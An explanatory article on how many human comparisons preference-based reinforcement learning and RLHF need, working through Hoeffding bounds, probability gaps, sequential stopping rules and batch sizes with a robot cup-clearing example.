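# How many human comparisons are needed: batch size, value gaps and the cost of learning from human feedback

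## What is being counted when people teach a machine by comparison

Learning from human comparisons is a way to train a machine when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it or give it a numerical score. The machine acts, a person compares two samples of its behaviour and picks the better one, and a learning algorithm moves the machine towards the kind of behaviour people prefer. Engineers have used the method on simulated robots, video games and the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is the wider field in which a machine learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. In RLHF, human comparisons take the place of that score.

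Every answer takes up somebody's time, so theorists ask how many answers are enough to find the best way of acting. Their results are sample-complexity bounds, which are proofs that a particular algorithm, given at least a certain amount of data, returns the right result with a stated probability. Papers measure the amount of data differently, so two bounds that look alike can imply very different amounts of human work.

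The theory started with search engines. Visitors to a search page rarely rate the results, but an operator can interleave the results of two ranking methods on one page and see which method's links get more clicks. Yue and Joachims (2009) turned this into a mathematical problem in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. Their learner can only compare two options at a time and observe which one wins. (A "bandit" is an option with an unknown payoff, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine.) At the same time, Yue, Broder and colleagues studied the case of a fixed list of K options in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*.

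Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, extended comparisons to long sequences of decisions. They showed people pairs of video clips, fitted a reward function to the answers (reward inference) and trained agents on that function. With 700 answers per task, simulated robots came close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves with the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 answers each, with more mixed results. These results were experimental. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, then claimed the first theoretical guarantee for this kind of learning, but it applies only in the limit of very long learning. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, gave what were, to their knowledge, the first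 bounds for a finite, stated number of comparisons.

### Clearing a table

Suppose a robot has to clear five cups from a table, and its makers want to know which of two grips is better. The reward of one attempt is the number of cups that reach the shelf unbroken. The careful grip saves four cups half the time and two cups the other half. The quick grip saves three cups or one, with equal chances. The makers don't know any of these figures. They can only let the robot run, show a person one recording of each grip, and ask which attempt went better.

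A *trajectory* is the full sequence of situations the robot met and moves it made, from the first cup to the last. For a language model, a trajectory is one answer. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in every situation. Here the policy is the choice of grip. If the robot also distinguished crowded tables from nearly empty ones, there would be two situations with two possible grips in each, which makes four policies. With ten situations there would be 1,024.

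The *expected reward* of an action is its average reward over many trajectories. It is three cups for the careful grip and two for the quick one, so the *value gap* Δ between them is one cup. A third action, the scoop, delivers all five cups one time in ten and smashes them all otherwise. Its expected reward is half a cup, so its gap to the careful grip is 2.5 cups. The smallest gap in the problem, Δ_min, is still one cup. The *reward range* D is the largest reward possible in any trajectory, which is five cups here.

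The person comparing the two recordings sees none of this. A careful run and a quick run can be paired in four equally likely ways: four cups against three, four against one, two against three, and two against one. The differences in reward are +1, +3, −1 and +1, which average to the value gap of 1 and have a variance σ² of 2. An *exact evaluator*, an idealised person who always picks the run with the higher reward, chooses the careful grip in three of the four cases. The *probability gap* g is the difference between that probability and the 0.5 of a coin toss, so g = 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Yue and Joachims call g the "distinguishability", which is apt because g, not Δ, determines how clearly the answers point to the better grip.

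Real people are not exact. When the results are close they sometimes pick the worse one, and theorists describe this with a *link function* u, a rule that turns a difference in reward into the chance that the person prefers the first side. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, ask little of it: u must equal one half when the rewards are equal, and must rise as the difference rises. The usual choice is the logistic curve,

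u(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

and a person who answers according to this curve follows the *Bradley–Terry model*. A lead of one cup then wins 73% of the time, a lead of three cups 95%, and a deficit of one cup 27%. (The minus sign matters. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, print the formula without it, an evident slip, since the better side would then be the less likely winner.) Some authors write the same model as a ratio, in which each option has a positive strength and wins in proportion to it. With strengths e³ and e², three cups beat two with probability e³/(e³ + e²), which is 73% again.

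Averaged over the four pairings, a Bradley–Terry person picks the careful grip 67% of the time, and the probability gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.17. The 67% reflects chance in both the robot's runs and the person's choices. Yue and Joachims include only the chance in the person's choices, because they apply the link function directly to the underlying values of the two options. For the table-clearing robot, their method would give 73% and overstate how easy the grips are to tell apart.

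The unit of reward also matters. In their simulations, Xu and colleagues divide the difference in reward by a constant c before applying the logistic curve. At c = 0.001, the simulated person is almost an exact evaluator. At c = 1, with total rewards of about 1, the chance of winning rises almost linearly with the difference in reward. A Bradley–Terry result quoted without the scale of the rewards therefore omits how noisy the person is.

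In voting theory, an action that beats every other action in more than half of their comparisons is called a *Condorcet winner*. For the exact evaluator, the careful grip is the Condorcet winner because it beats the quick grip 75% of the time and the scoop 90% of the time. But the action with the highest expected reward is not always the Condorcet winner. Xu and colleagues compare a policy that earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing with a policy that always earns 0.01. The first policy has ten times the expected reward but loses 90% of the comparisons. They also prove that three policies can beat one another in a circle, which leaves no Condorcet winner among them. Zhang and colleagues prove that these problems disappear if the person is shown large enough batches of runs and judges each batch by its average.

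The last term to define is the *confidence* δ, the permitted probability that the whole procedure returns a wrong answer. If the makers ask the exact evaluator about one pair of runs and adopt the winner, they wrongly pick the quick grip one time in four. If they ask about nine independent pairs and go with the majority, the chance of error falls to 4.9%, so nine questions are enough for δ = 0.05. With the Bradley–Terry person, the chance of error after nine questions is about 14%. These calculations require the exact winning chance, which nobody has in practice. Theorists instead use Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value.

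### Trajectories, questions and reading

After the makers have asked their nine questions, the robot has made 18 runs, and the person has watched 18 recordings and given nine answers. In this simplest arrangement, you can work out the others from any one figure, which may be why so many papers report only one. That is no longer possible once the arrangement changes.

| Arrangement | Trajectories generated | Questions asked | Trajectories read |
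|---|---|---|---|
| Nine single pairs, one person | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| Nine pairs of batches, ten trajectories a side | 180 | 9 | 180 |
| Nine single pairs, each shown to a panel of five | 18 | 45 | 90 |
| 2,000 practice runs, nine single pairs shown to one person | 2,000 | 9 | 18 |

Each of the lower rows corresponds to a design in the literature. Zhang and colleagues show the person M trajectories from each action and ask which batch is better on average. M is the *batch size*, which is 10 in the table. Zhang and Ying show every pair of trajectories to a panel of J people to estimate how strongly people prefer one trajectory to the other. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the agent trained on the rest using the fitted reward.

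Strictly, *sample complexity* is the number of trajectories generated, and *query complexity* is the number of questions asked. Xu and colleagues keep the two apart because comparisons come from human workers and usually cost more than exploration. They count individual steps rather than trajectories, so a run of ten decisions adds ten to their total. They analyse two versions of one algorithm, and the version that needs fewer steps needs more comparisons. For a task with 100 situations, ten decisions per run and a tolerated error of 0.1, the leading terms of their bounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, suggest that switching to this version cuts the steps by a factor of 100 and raises the comparisons by a factor of ten. Which version is cheaper overall depends on the price of human comparisons relative to that of simulator steps.

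Zhang and colleagues state their bound in episodes, another word for trajectories. The person answers one question for every 2M trajectories the algorithm collects in a given situation, where M is the batch size. A result of 1,800 trajectories would mean 90 questions at a batch size of 10 and nine at a batch size of 100, but the person would have to read all 1,800 trajectories in both cases.

Hardly any of the theory measures reading, though it is probably the closest of these quantities to the wage bill. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors took three to five seconds over a typical query with clips of one to two seconds. People needed a while just to grasp the situation in very short clips, and for longer clips the time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Compared with earlier work in which people compared whole trajectories, Christiano and colleagues collected about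 a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. Counting comparisons would therefore overstate the increase in labor cost by a factor of at least ten.

### Bounds in ε and bounds in the gap

Regret is the running total of what a learner loses by trying options other than the best one while it learns. Yue and Joachims measure each loss as a probability gap, so a duel between the careful grip and the quick grip adds 0.25, nine such duels add 2.25, and a duel of the careful grip against itself adds nothing.

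Often the makers do not mind what the robot does during training and only want a good policy at the end. A *worst-case* bound for this purpose starts from a tolerated error ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose expected reward lies within ε of the best, and the stated amount of data has to be enough on every problem of a given size. For a task with S situations, A actions in each and H decisions per run, Xu and colleagues need on the order of

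H² · S · A · log(S/δ) / ε²

comparisons, under some regularity conditions on people's preferences. "On the order of" hides a constant factor, so the formula gives the growth of the cost and not the cost itself. Halving ε quadruples the number of comparisons. Extra confidence is cheap by contrast, because δ sits inside a logarithm: with 20 situations, a reduction of δ from 0.05 to 0.005 adds less than 40%. Xu and colleagues also note that no algorithm can get by with fewer than about S · A / ε² comparisons in the worst case, so the inverse square of ε is there to stay.

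For the table-clearing robot, such a bound requires 25 times as many comparisons at a tolerance of 0.1 cups as at 0.5 cups, even though the careful grip is the answer in both cases because its nearest rival is a whole cup behind. An *instance-dependent* bound avoids this waste by replacing ε with the gaps in the specific problem. The dueling-bandit work already had bounds of this form. Yue and colleagues show that regret over T duels among K options grows as (K/g) · log T, where g is the probability gap between the two best options. Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm finds the best policy rather than one within ε of it, and with a suitable batch size the number of trajectories grows with the inverse square of the smallest value gap.

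Bounds that depend on the gap become very large when two actions are nearly equal. Resolving a gap of 0.01 cups takes ten thousand times as many comparisons as resolving a gap of one cup, and few robot owners would answer that many questions to save one cup in a hundred runs. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, prove a guarantee that is always the better of a gap bound and a worst-case bound. Over T rounds, their algorithm's regret is of the order of √T or d/Δ, whichever is smaller, and the number of questions is of the order of T or d²/Δ², whichever is smaller, where Δ is the gap and d measures how rich a family of preference rules the learner has to consider. Ignoring constants, with T = 10,000, d = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, a gap of 0.25 gives a regret of 40 and 1,600 questions. At a gap of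 0.01, the gap terms would be 1,000 and a million, so the worst-case terms apply instead, giving a regret of 100 and a question in every round.

The gap is also unknown before the questions begin, so an instance-dependent bound is hard to use for planning how many comparisons to collect. Sekhari and colleagues designed their algorithm to run without knowing the gap. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues likewise stops by itself once the answers have separated the best action from the rest, but somebody still has to choose the batch size in advance, and the size needed depends on the same unknown gap.

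## How many comparisons settle one pair of actions

Suppose the makers of the table-clearing robot ask one person to compare the same two grips repeatedly, with a fresh recording of each grip every time. The better grip wins each comparison with probability 1/2 + g, so each answer is like the toss of a biased coin, and the makers have to find out which side it favors. The simplest procedure is to choose the number of comparisons n in advance and adopt the grip that wins more of them. The recordings must be fresh because the calculation treats the answers as independent, and ten verdicts from one person on the same two recordings would tell the makers little more than one verdict would.

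### Hoeffding's inequality

The makers can go wrong only if the better grip wins half of the comparisons or fewer. Its share of wins has then fallen at least g below its expected value. Wassily Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, which appeared in 1963, limits the chance of such a shortfall for any independent values that lie between known limits. The bound depends only on those limits, so nobody needs to know anything else about how the values vary. In the general form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, each value may have its own limits. With a win coded as 1 and a loss as 0, the inequality becomes

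P(the better grip wins at most half of n comparisons) ≤ e^(−2ng²).

To prove the bound, let S be the number of wins by which the better grip falls short of expectation. An error requires S to be at least ng, which for any positive number t is the same as e^(tS) being at least e^(tng). A positive quantity with a low average can't often exceed a high level (Markov's inequality), so the chance of an error is at most the average of e^(tS) divided by e^(tng). Because S is a sum with one term per answer, e^(tS) is a product of n factors, and because the answers are independent, the average of that product is the product of the factors' averages. Each term has mean zero and a range of one, so Hoeffding's lemma, which TU Berlin's *Hoeffding's Inequality* states, caps each factor's average at e^(t²/8). The chance of an error is therefore at most e^(nt²/8 − tng) for every positive t. Choosing t = 4g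 minimizes this bound and gives e^(−2ng²).

To keep the chance of error below δ, the makers need

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2g²).

| Probability gap g | Better grip wins | Comparisons for δ = 0.05 | Comparisons for δ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70% | 38 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 150 | 265 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 600 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 51% | 15,000 | 26,500 |

Making an error ten times less likely takes 77% more answers, while detecting a gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. The number of answers grows with the inverse square of the gap because of how random variation averages out. Among n answers, the share of wins typically differs from its expected value by about 0.5/√n, which is five percentage points after 100 answers and 2.5 after 400. Detecting a gap half as wide requires halving this noise, which takes four times as many answers.

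Papers that bound errors in both directions use ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ), which raises the number of comparisons from 150 to 185. The makers don't need this, because they can be misled only if the better grip wins fewer comparisons than expected.

For the exact evaluator, who picks the careful grip 75% of the time, the formula gives 24 comparisons, while the exact calculation gave nine. Hoeffding's count is always enough, but it can be far more than needed, so it can't by itself establish that small gaps require many comparisons.

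### Why no method avoids the inverse square

A lower bound is a proof that every possible method needs at least a certain number of answers. To derive one, we can make the problem as easy as possible while leaving something to find out. In this version, the makers already know that one of the two grips wins 60% of the comparisons and only have to find out which.

Each answer is 1.5 times as likely if the grip it favours is the better one than if the other grip is. On a logarithmic scale, each answer therefore moves the evidence by ln 1.5, or 0.405, toward the grip it favours. If the careful grip is better, 60% of the answers move the evidence toward it and 40% move the evidence away, for an average gain of 0.2 × 0.405 = 0.081 per answer. This average is the *relative entropy* between the two coins, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For coins with chances 1/2 + g and 1/2 − g, it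 is close to 8g² when g is small.

The final verdict can also be treated as a coin flip. It must come out as "careful" at least 95% of the time if the careful grip is better, and at most 5% of the time if it is not. The relative entropy between those two cases is 2.65. Since the makers compute the verdict from the answers, it can't provide more evidence about which case holds than the answers do. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, turn this into an inequality in which the average number of answers, multiplied by the relative entropy of one answer, must be at least the relative entropy of the verdict. Here the average is at least 2.65/0.081, or about 33 answers. This minimum applies whatever rule the makers use to decide when to stop. Halving the gap g roughly quadruples the minimum, because the relative entropy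 of one answer is about 8g².

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, had already established the inverse-square relationship in a related problem, where the learner tries coins one at a time to find one whose chance of heads is within ε of the best. They compare a case in which a particular coin is fair with a case in which it is slightly better than all the others. A learner who has tried that coin only a few times would see similar results in both cases, and so would too often reject the coin when it is the best. An earlier proof by Anthony and Bartlett covered only two options and only methods that fix the number of trials in advance. Mannor and Tsitsiklis let the learner use all earlier results to choose each trial and decide when to stop.

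Their theorem shows how the required number of trials grows, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of that number. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the constants in their proof give a lower bound of less than two trials per coin. The relative-entropy argument gives a much tighter lower bound of 33 answers, which a real procedure can nearly reach.

### How much of the 150 is real

Hoeffding's 150 answers and the minimum of 33 are for the same gap, g = 0.1, and the same confidence, and part of the difference comes from the proof. If the makers treat the share of wins as following a bell curve, about 65 answers are enough for the better grip to win more than half of them 95% of the time. An exact calculation for the coin agrees to within two or three answers. The other 85 come from the proof's use of a smooth exponential in place of a sharp line between right and wrong verdicts, which counts some of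 the harmless outcomes as errors. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, recounts that nobody improved Hoeffding's bounds until Talagrand inserted "certain missing factors" in 1995.

The drop from 65 answers to 33 comes from not fixing the number of answers in advance. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) founded the theory of tests in which the experimenter checks the evidence after every observation and stops when it is strong enough. Under Wald's test, the makers stop as soon as one grip is ahead by a set number of wins. A required lead of eight takes 37 answers on average and gives a wrong verdict 3.8% of the time, while a lead of seven takes 31 answers and gives a wrong verdict 5.5% of the time. The figure of 33 is for an error rate of exactly 5%, which no whole-number lead produces. In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, among all tests with error rates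 no higher, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average. But some runs take much longer than average. With a required lead of eight, 11% are still undecided after 66 answers, when the fixed-number procedure would be finished, and 3% after 100.

| Answers needed at g = 0.1 | δ = 0.05 | δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, Hoeffding's inequality | 150 | 691 |
| Fixed number, normal approximation | 65 | 540 |
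| Wald's test with known gap, average | 33 | 170 |
| Minimum average for any method if the gap is unknown | 132 | 686 |

As the confidence rises, Hoeffding's bound goes from requiring more than double the comparisons given by the normal approximation to requiring about 28% more. Wald's test also saves more comparisons relative to a fixed number, with the ratio growing towards the factor of four that Kaufmann and colleagues give for normally distributed rewards with known values.

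But Wald's test depends on knowing the gap, because it treats a grip that is not ahead by 0.1 as behind by 0.1. Makers who don't know the gap must also rule out that the quick grip is slightly better, so they have to tell a 60% coin from one that lands heads just under half the time. The relative entropy per answer is then only 0.020, about 2g², a quarter of what it was before, and the same inequality gives a minimum of 132. Kaufmann and colleagues prove in a closely related setting, where the learner samples two options directly, that the advantage of sequential stopping disappears when the values are unknown.

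If the makers know the gap and fix the number of comparisons in advance, they need fewer than half of the 150, and the rest are an artefact of the proof. If they don't know the gap, they need nearly all of them, because ln(1/δ)/(2g²) is almost exactly the number required when the gap is unknown. The proofs agree on this number by coincidence, but the agreement is useful because makers usually don't know the gap.

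### From a gap in reward to a gap in probability

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the value gap Δ and the probability gap g are easy to connect when the difference in reward is small. The logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 where the rewards are equal, so a lead of Δ raises the chance of winning by about Δ/4. With g = Δ/4, Hoeffding's count becomes

n ≈ 8 ln(1/δ) / Δ².

Suppose each grip's reward never varied and the careful grip earned 0.45 more. The logistic curve gives the careful grip a 61.1% chance of winning, so g = 0.11 and the makers need 123 comparisons at δ = 0.05. The shortcut gives 119, which is slightly low because the curve flattens as the gap grows. For large gaps, the curve flattens so much that the inverse-square law in Δ no longer holds.

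The shortcut still works when rewards vary from run to run, as long as all the differences are small, because the average chance of winning depends only on the average difference where the curve is straight. The table-clearing robot's runs differ by up to three cups, which is too much for the shortcut. The Bradley–Terry person picks the careful grip 67% of the time, while a gap of one cup and a slope of 1/4 would suggest 75%. The shortcut would give 24 comparisons, but Hoeffding's formula with the true g gives 52. Anyone who estimates the number of comparisons from Δ alone should therefore check how much single runs vary.

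The unit of reward matters here too. If a person needs a lead twice as large to be equally sure, g halves and the number of comparisons quadruples.

### Stopping when nobody knows the gap

Makers who don't know g can't reliably judge the grips by watching the score and stopping as soon as an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the winning chance excludes one half. Such an interval is correct 95% of the time for a single look after a number of answers chosen in advance, and every further look adds another chance of a false alarm. If the two grips are equally good, the lead swings back and forth, and by the law of the iterated logarithm its largest swings grow slightly faster than √n, while the ordinary interval allows only for √n. Someone who keeps watching is therefore certain to see a false verdict eventually.

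Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, warn roboticists about a milder form of the same mistake. If a laboratory runs a fixed-size test on two robot policies, gets no clear result, then adds trials and tests again, the second test no longer has its stated error rate.

The makers can check the results after every answer if they use a stopping rule based on a gambling game. A gambler starts with one dollar and, before each answer, bets 20% of the fortune on the careful grip at even odds. The fortune grows by a fifth when the careful grip wins and shrinks by a fifth when it loses. If the careful grip is no better than the quick one, the game doesn't favour the gambler, and by a theorem that Ville published in 1939, the chance that the fortune *ever* reaches 20 dollars is at most one in twenty. The makers can therefore adopt the careful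 grip when the gambler has 20 dollars. Likewise, they can adopt the quick grip when a second gambler, who bets on that grip, reaches 20 dollars. If the careful grip wins 60% of the comparisons, the gambler backing it reaches 20 dollars after about 149 answers on average.

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that this is the best possible average for a test that keeps false alarms at 5% and is sure to stop whenever the careful grip is better. (The minimum of 132 is a little lower because it also allows for runs that end early with the wrong verdict.)

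A stake of 20% suits a gap of 0.1. If the careful grip wins only 54% of the comparisons, the same stake loses money in the long run and the test may never end. A gambler who doesn't know the gap can spread the dollar evenly over all stakes from 0 to 100% and bet each portion separately. The portions with unsuitable stakes shrink, and those with suitable stakes must make up for the losses. The test then takes about 50 answers at g = 0.2, 240 at 0.1, 1,100 at 0.05 and 37,000 at 0.01. That is about a third more than Hoeffding's count at g = 0.2 and about 2.4 times his count at 0.01, because the excess grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues also needs extra comparisons because of a logarithmic term. It adopts an action once the lower end of a confidence interval for its chance of winning has reached one half against every rival, and the formula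 for the interval's width includes the logarithm of the number of runs so far.

Better rules can reduce the surcharge for tiny gaps but can't abolish it. Farrell proved in 1964, for some standard families of distributions, that at a fixed error rate the average number of observations must grow at least as fast as

(1/g²) · ln ln(1/g)

as the gap closes, and Agrawal and colleagues extend the result to much broader classes of data. The double logarithm hardly moves: it is 0.8 at g = 0.1 and 2.2 at g = 0.0001. Kaufmann and colleagues give an explicit stopping rule whose threshold grows at this slow rate. Applied to the two grips at g = 0.1, it would take about 460 answers, nearly twice as many as the gambler with the divided dollar, because its fixed terms are large. It would overtake the gambler only after millions of answers. For a budget of human comparisons, a rule with a plain logarithm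 and small constants is the better choice.

### Ties and the tolerance ε

If the two grips are equally good, no amount of evidence will separate them. In that case, a rule that errs at most 5% of the time for every nonzero gap must run forever at least 90% of the time, because it can give each of the two possible verdicts at most 5% of the time. If the grips are nearly tied, with g = 0.001, Hoeffding's count is still about 1.5 million answers.

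Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem of ties by assuming that every situation has exactly one best action. Where that assumption fails, they suggest building the smallest gap, Δ_min, into the algorithm so that a duel between two equally good actions ends. This works if Δ_min is known. Otherwise the designers have to choose a tolerance ε, as in the worst-case bounds. Mannor and Tsitsiklis include such a tolerance in their definition of a correct method. In their more detailed bound, an option within ε of the best adds a term of order 1/ε², no matter how close to the best it is.

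The tolerance limits how many comparisons are needed. Suppose the makers don't care about differences in reward below 0.2. Under Bradley–Terry, with steady runs, this corresponds to g = 0.05, and 600 comparisons are enough. The makers adopt whichever action is ahead after the last answer. If the true gap is 0.2 or more, they choose the worse action at most 5% of the time, and if it is smaller, either action is acceptable to them. Halving the tolerance to 0.1 raises the limit to about 2,400 comparisons.

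It is still possible to stop early when the gap turns out to be wide. The permitted error must then be divided between the early stop and the final count, and an even split raises the maximum from 600 answers to 738. But a pair with g = 0.2 usually takes about 60 answers, so allowing an early stop is worthwhile unless most of the pairs are close to a tie.

Robot laboratories already do roughly this when they compare policies by success or failure rather than by human preference. In Snyder and colleagues' procedure, the evaluator sets the error rate and the maximum number of trials beforehand. The test stops early if the evidence is sufficient, and ends without a verdict if it reaches the maximum with no clear result. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing sequential tests. In the experiments in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), easy comparisons ended on average well before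 the 1,000-sample limit.

Physical trials are much scarcer than that. Snyder and colleagues report that each setting usually gets 10 to 60, because somebody has to reset the scene every time. A person who answers 50 comparisons can reliably separate two actions only if the better one wins about 61% of the time by the normal approximation, or 67% by Hoeffding's inequality. If the pair is closer than that, the makers must collect more answers, accept a looser tolerance or make each answer more informative.

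## Why a single example can favour the wrong action, and how large a batch corrects it

Collecting more answers helps only if the better action wins more than half of its comparisons. If it wins fewer than half, the probability gap g is negative, and the makers become more confident in the wrong action as they collect more answers. The better of the two policies that Xu and colleagues compare wins fewer than half of its comparisons. Zhang and colleagues construct a similar case, and their proof gives a batch size that corrects it.

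### Better on average, worse nine times in ten

The example compares a risky action with a steady one. The risky action pays D with probability 1/D and otherwise pays 1 − ε, where ε lies between 0 and 1. The steady action always pays 1. With D = 10 and ε = 0.5, the risky action's expected reward is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, so it is better by a value gap Δ of 0.45. But an exact evaluator who sees one trajectory of each action prefers the risky one only when it has just paid 10, which happens in 10% of comparisons. A majority vote over nine such comparisons chooses the steady action 99.9% of the time.

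Counting the answers differently would not help. If the jackpot were 2 instead of 10, the risky action's expected reward would be 0.65, and the steady action would be the right choice. The evaluator would still pick the risky action in one comparison in ten, so the answers would look the same in both problems, however many the makers collected. A single comparison records which trajectory is ahead but not by how much, and with the jackpot at 10, the risky action is better only because its rare wins are large.

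Rare failures can also mislead the evaluator, by making a risky action look better than it is. Subtracting every reward in the example from 10 gives the risky action a reward of 9.5 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 8.55. The steady action now has a reward of 9, so it is the better one. But the evaluator prefers the risky action in 90% of single comparisons, because most recordings of it contain no failure.

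Larger batches can also break up circles like the one that Xu and colleagues found among policies. Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues (2013), in *Intransitive Dice*, trace such circles to a note that Steinhaus and Trybuła published in 1959. They also describe four dice by Bradley Efron that beat one another in a circle, each with probability 2/3. In the usual version, one die has a 3 on every face. Another has two 6s and four 2s, which gives it the highest average of the four, but it loses to the die of 3s two times in three. If the players roll twice and add the results, a single 6 gives it at least 8 against 6, so it wins five times in nine. With two rolls it also wins more often than it loses against each of the other two dice, so a batch of two is enough to put it ahead of all three.

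Batches correct these circles because chance in the rewards causes them. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) deals with circles caused by disagreement among evaluators. If three people rank three answers in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, and larger batches would not change any of those votes.

### How the winning chance rises and falls

Suppose the evaluator now sees M trajectories of each action and picks the action with the higher average return. The steady action's returns add up to M. The risky action's returns add up to 0.5M, plus 9.5 for every jackpot. The risky action therefore wins if it produces more than M/19 jackpots.

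| Batch size M | Jackpots needed to win | Risky action wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 19% |
| 4 | 1 | 34% |
| 6 | 1 | 47% |
| 7 | 1 | 52% |
| 10 | 1 | 65% |
| 18 | 1 | 85% |
| 20 | 2 | 61% |
| 37 | 2 | 90% |
| 39 | 3 | 76% |

Up to a batch size of 18, one jackpot is enough for the risky action to win the comparison. The chance of at least one jackpot is 1 − 0.9^M, so the risky action first wins more than half the time at M = 7. The chance that every trajectory misses the jackpot is 53% with six trajectories and 48% with seven. The value gap does not affect this threshold, because one jackpot outweighs six ordinary runs whatever ε is.

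The risky action's chance of winning drops at some larger batch sizes because the losses from ordinary runs add up and cancel a jackpot's gain. A jackpot pays 9 more than the steady action, and each ordinary run pays 0.5 less, so one jackpot makes up for 18 ordinary runs. A batch of 19 with a single jackpot is therefore a tie. From 20 on, the risky action needs two jackpots to win, and its chance of winning falls from 85% to 61%. The chance drops again after 37 and after 56, but by less each time, because a large batch usually contains more jackpots than are required to win.

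In this example, the drops never take the winning chance back below one half, but they do when the gap is smaller. At ε = 0.9, an ordinary run yields only 0.1, the gap shrinks to 0.09, and one jackpot makes up for just ten ordinary runs. The risky action then wins 65% of comparisons at a batch size of 10 but only 34% at a batch size of 12. Its majority returns and disappears several more times before becoming permanent at M = 67. So even if comparisons favour the better action at one batch size, they may not at a slightly larger one.

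In simulations, Zhang and colleagues ran their learning algorithm on a version of this problem with D = 10. The algorithm settled on the wrong action with batches of two and four trajectories, for which the risky action wins 19% and 34% of comparisons, but found the right one with large batches.

*Maximally Nontransitive Dice* (Buhler, Graham and Hales, 2018) describes three dice with the faces 2, 6, 7, then 1, 5, 9, and then 3, 4, 8. The first usually beats the second, the second usually beats the third and the third usually beats the first, but if each player adds up two rolls, all three results reverse. The paper also constructs sets of any number of dice in which every possible pattern of winners and losers keeps recurring as the number of rolls grows. This can happen only if the dice have equal averages. If two dice have different averages, the one with the higher average wins more often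 than it loses once the number of rolls is large enough. So for any value gap, however small, every batch above a certain size is more likely to favour the better action than the worse one.

### A batch size that is always sufficient

Lemma 1 of Zhang and colleagues gives a batch size that works for every problem with the same reward range and the same smallest gap. The best action in each situation is the Condorcet winner if

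M ≥ 8D² / Δ_min².

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality again, this time on the M rewards behind one answer instead of on the n answers.

1. Number the trajectories on each side from 1 to M. Let X₁ be the reward of the best action's first trajectory minus the reward of its rival's first trajectory, and define X₂ to X_M in the same way. These differences are independent, and each has an expected value of Δ.
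2. The evaluator fails to pick the best action only if the average of the differences is zero or less. The average has then fallen at least Δ below its expected value.
3. Every reward lies between 0 and D, so every difference lies between −D and D, a range of 2D.
4. For M independent values with a range of r, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of such a shortfall to e^(−2MΔ²/r²). *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes out this version, with the squared range in the denominator, for tests of robot policies. With r = 2D, it becomes

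P(wrong verdict) ≤ e^(−MΔ²/(2D²)).

5. If M is at least 8D²/Δ², the exponent is −4 or lower, and the chance of a wrong verdict is at most e^(−4), or 1.8%. The best action therefore wins far more than half of its comparisons with this rival.
6. A rival with a wider gap needs a smaller batch, so the batch size for Δ_min covers every rival in every situation.

For D = 10 and Δ = 0.45, the lemma requires 3,951 trajectories on each side, so the evaluator would have to read 7,902 of them to give one answer. The actual chance of a wrong answer at that batch size is less than one in 10²⁵.

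Part of this excess is easy to remove, because the proof establishes a majority of at least 98% when a Condorcet winner needs only a bare majority. The bound in step 4 falls below one half once M exceeds 2 ln 2 × D²/Δ², which is 685 trajectories in the example.

The pairing in step 1 increases the required batch size by another factor of two. The trajectories on the two sides are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality also applies to the 2M separate rewards, each with a range of D. The squared ranges then sum to 2MD² instead of 4MD², the bound improves to e^(−MΔ²/D²), and 343 trajectories are enough for a majority. Zhang and colleagues did not need either reduction, because the lemma only has to show how the batch size grows with D and Δ.

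### Range is not variance

The D² in Zhang and colleagues' bound is the square of the reward range, although they write that it "characterizes the variance of reward for a single trajectory". The variance of a reward between 0 and D is at most D²/4, and it is that large only if half of the trajectories have reward 0 and the other half have reward D. In the example, D² is 100. The risky action's reward has variance 0.1 × 0.9 × 9.5² = 8.1 and the steady action's has zero variance, so the variance of the reward difference, σ², is also 8.1.

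Hoeffding's inequality can't use this lower figure. As *Tighter Confidence Intervals for Rating Systems* (2019) explains, for values between 0 and 1 the inequality in effect replaces the variance with 1/4, the largest variance such values can have. D² therefore gives the right order of magnitude for the most erratic trajectories but can be far too high for the rest.

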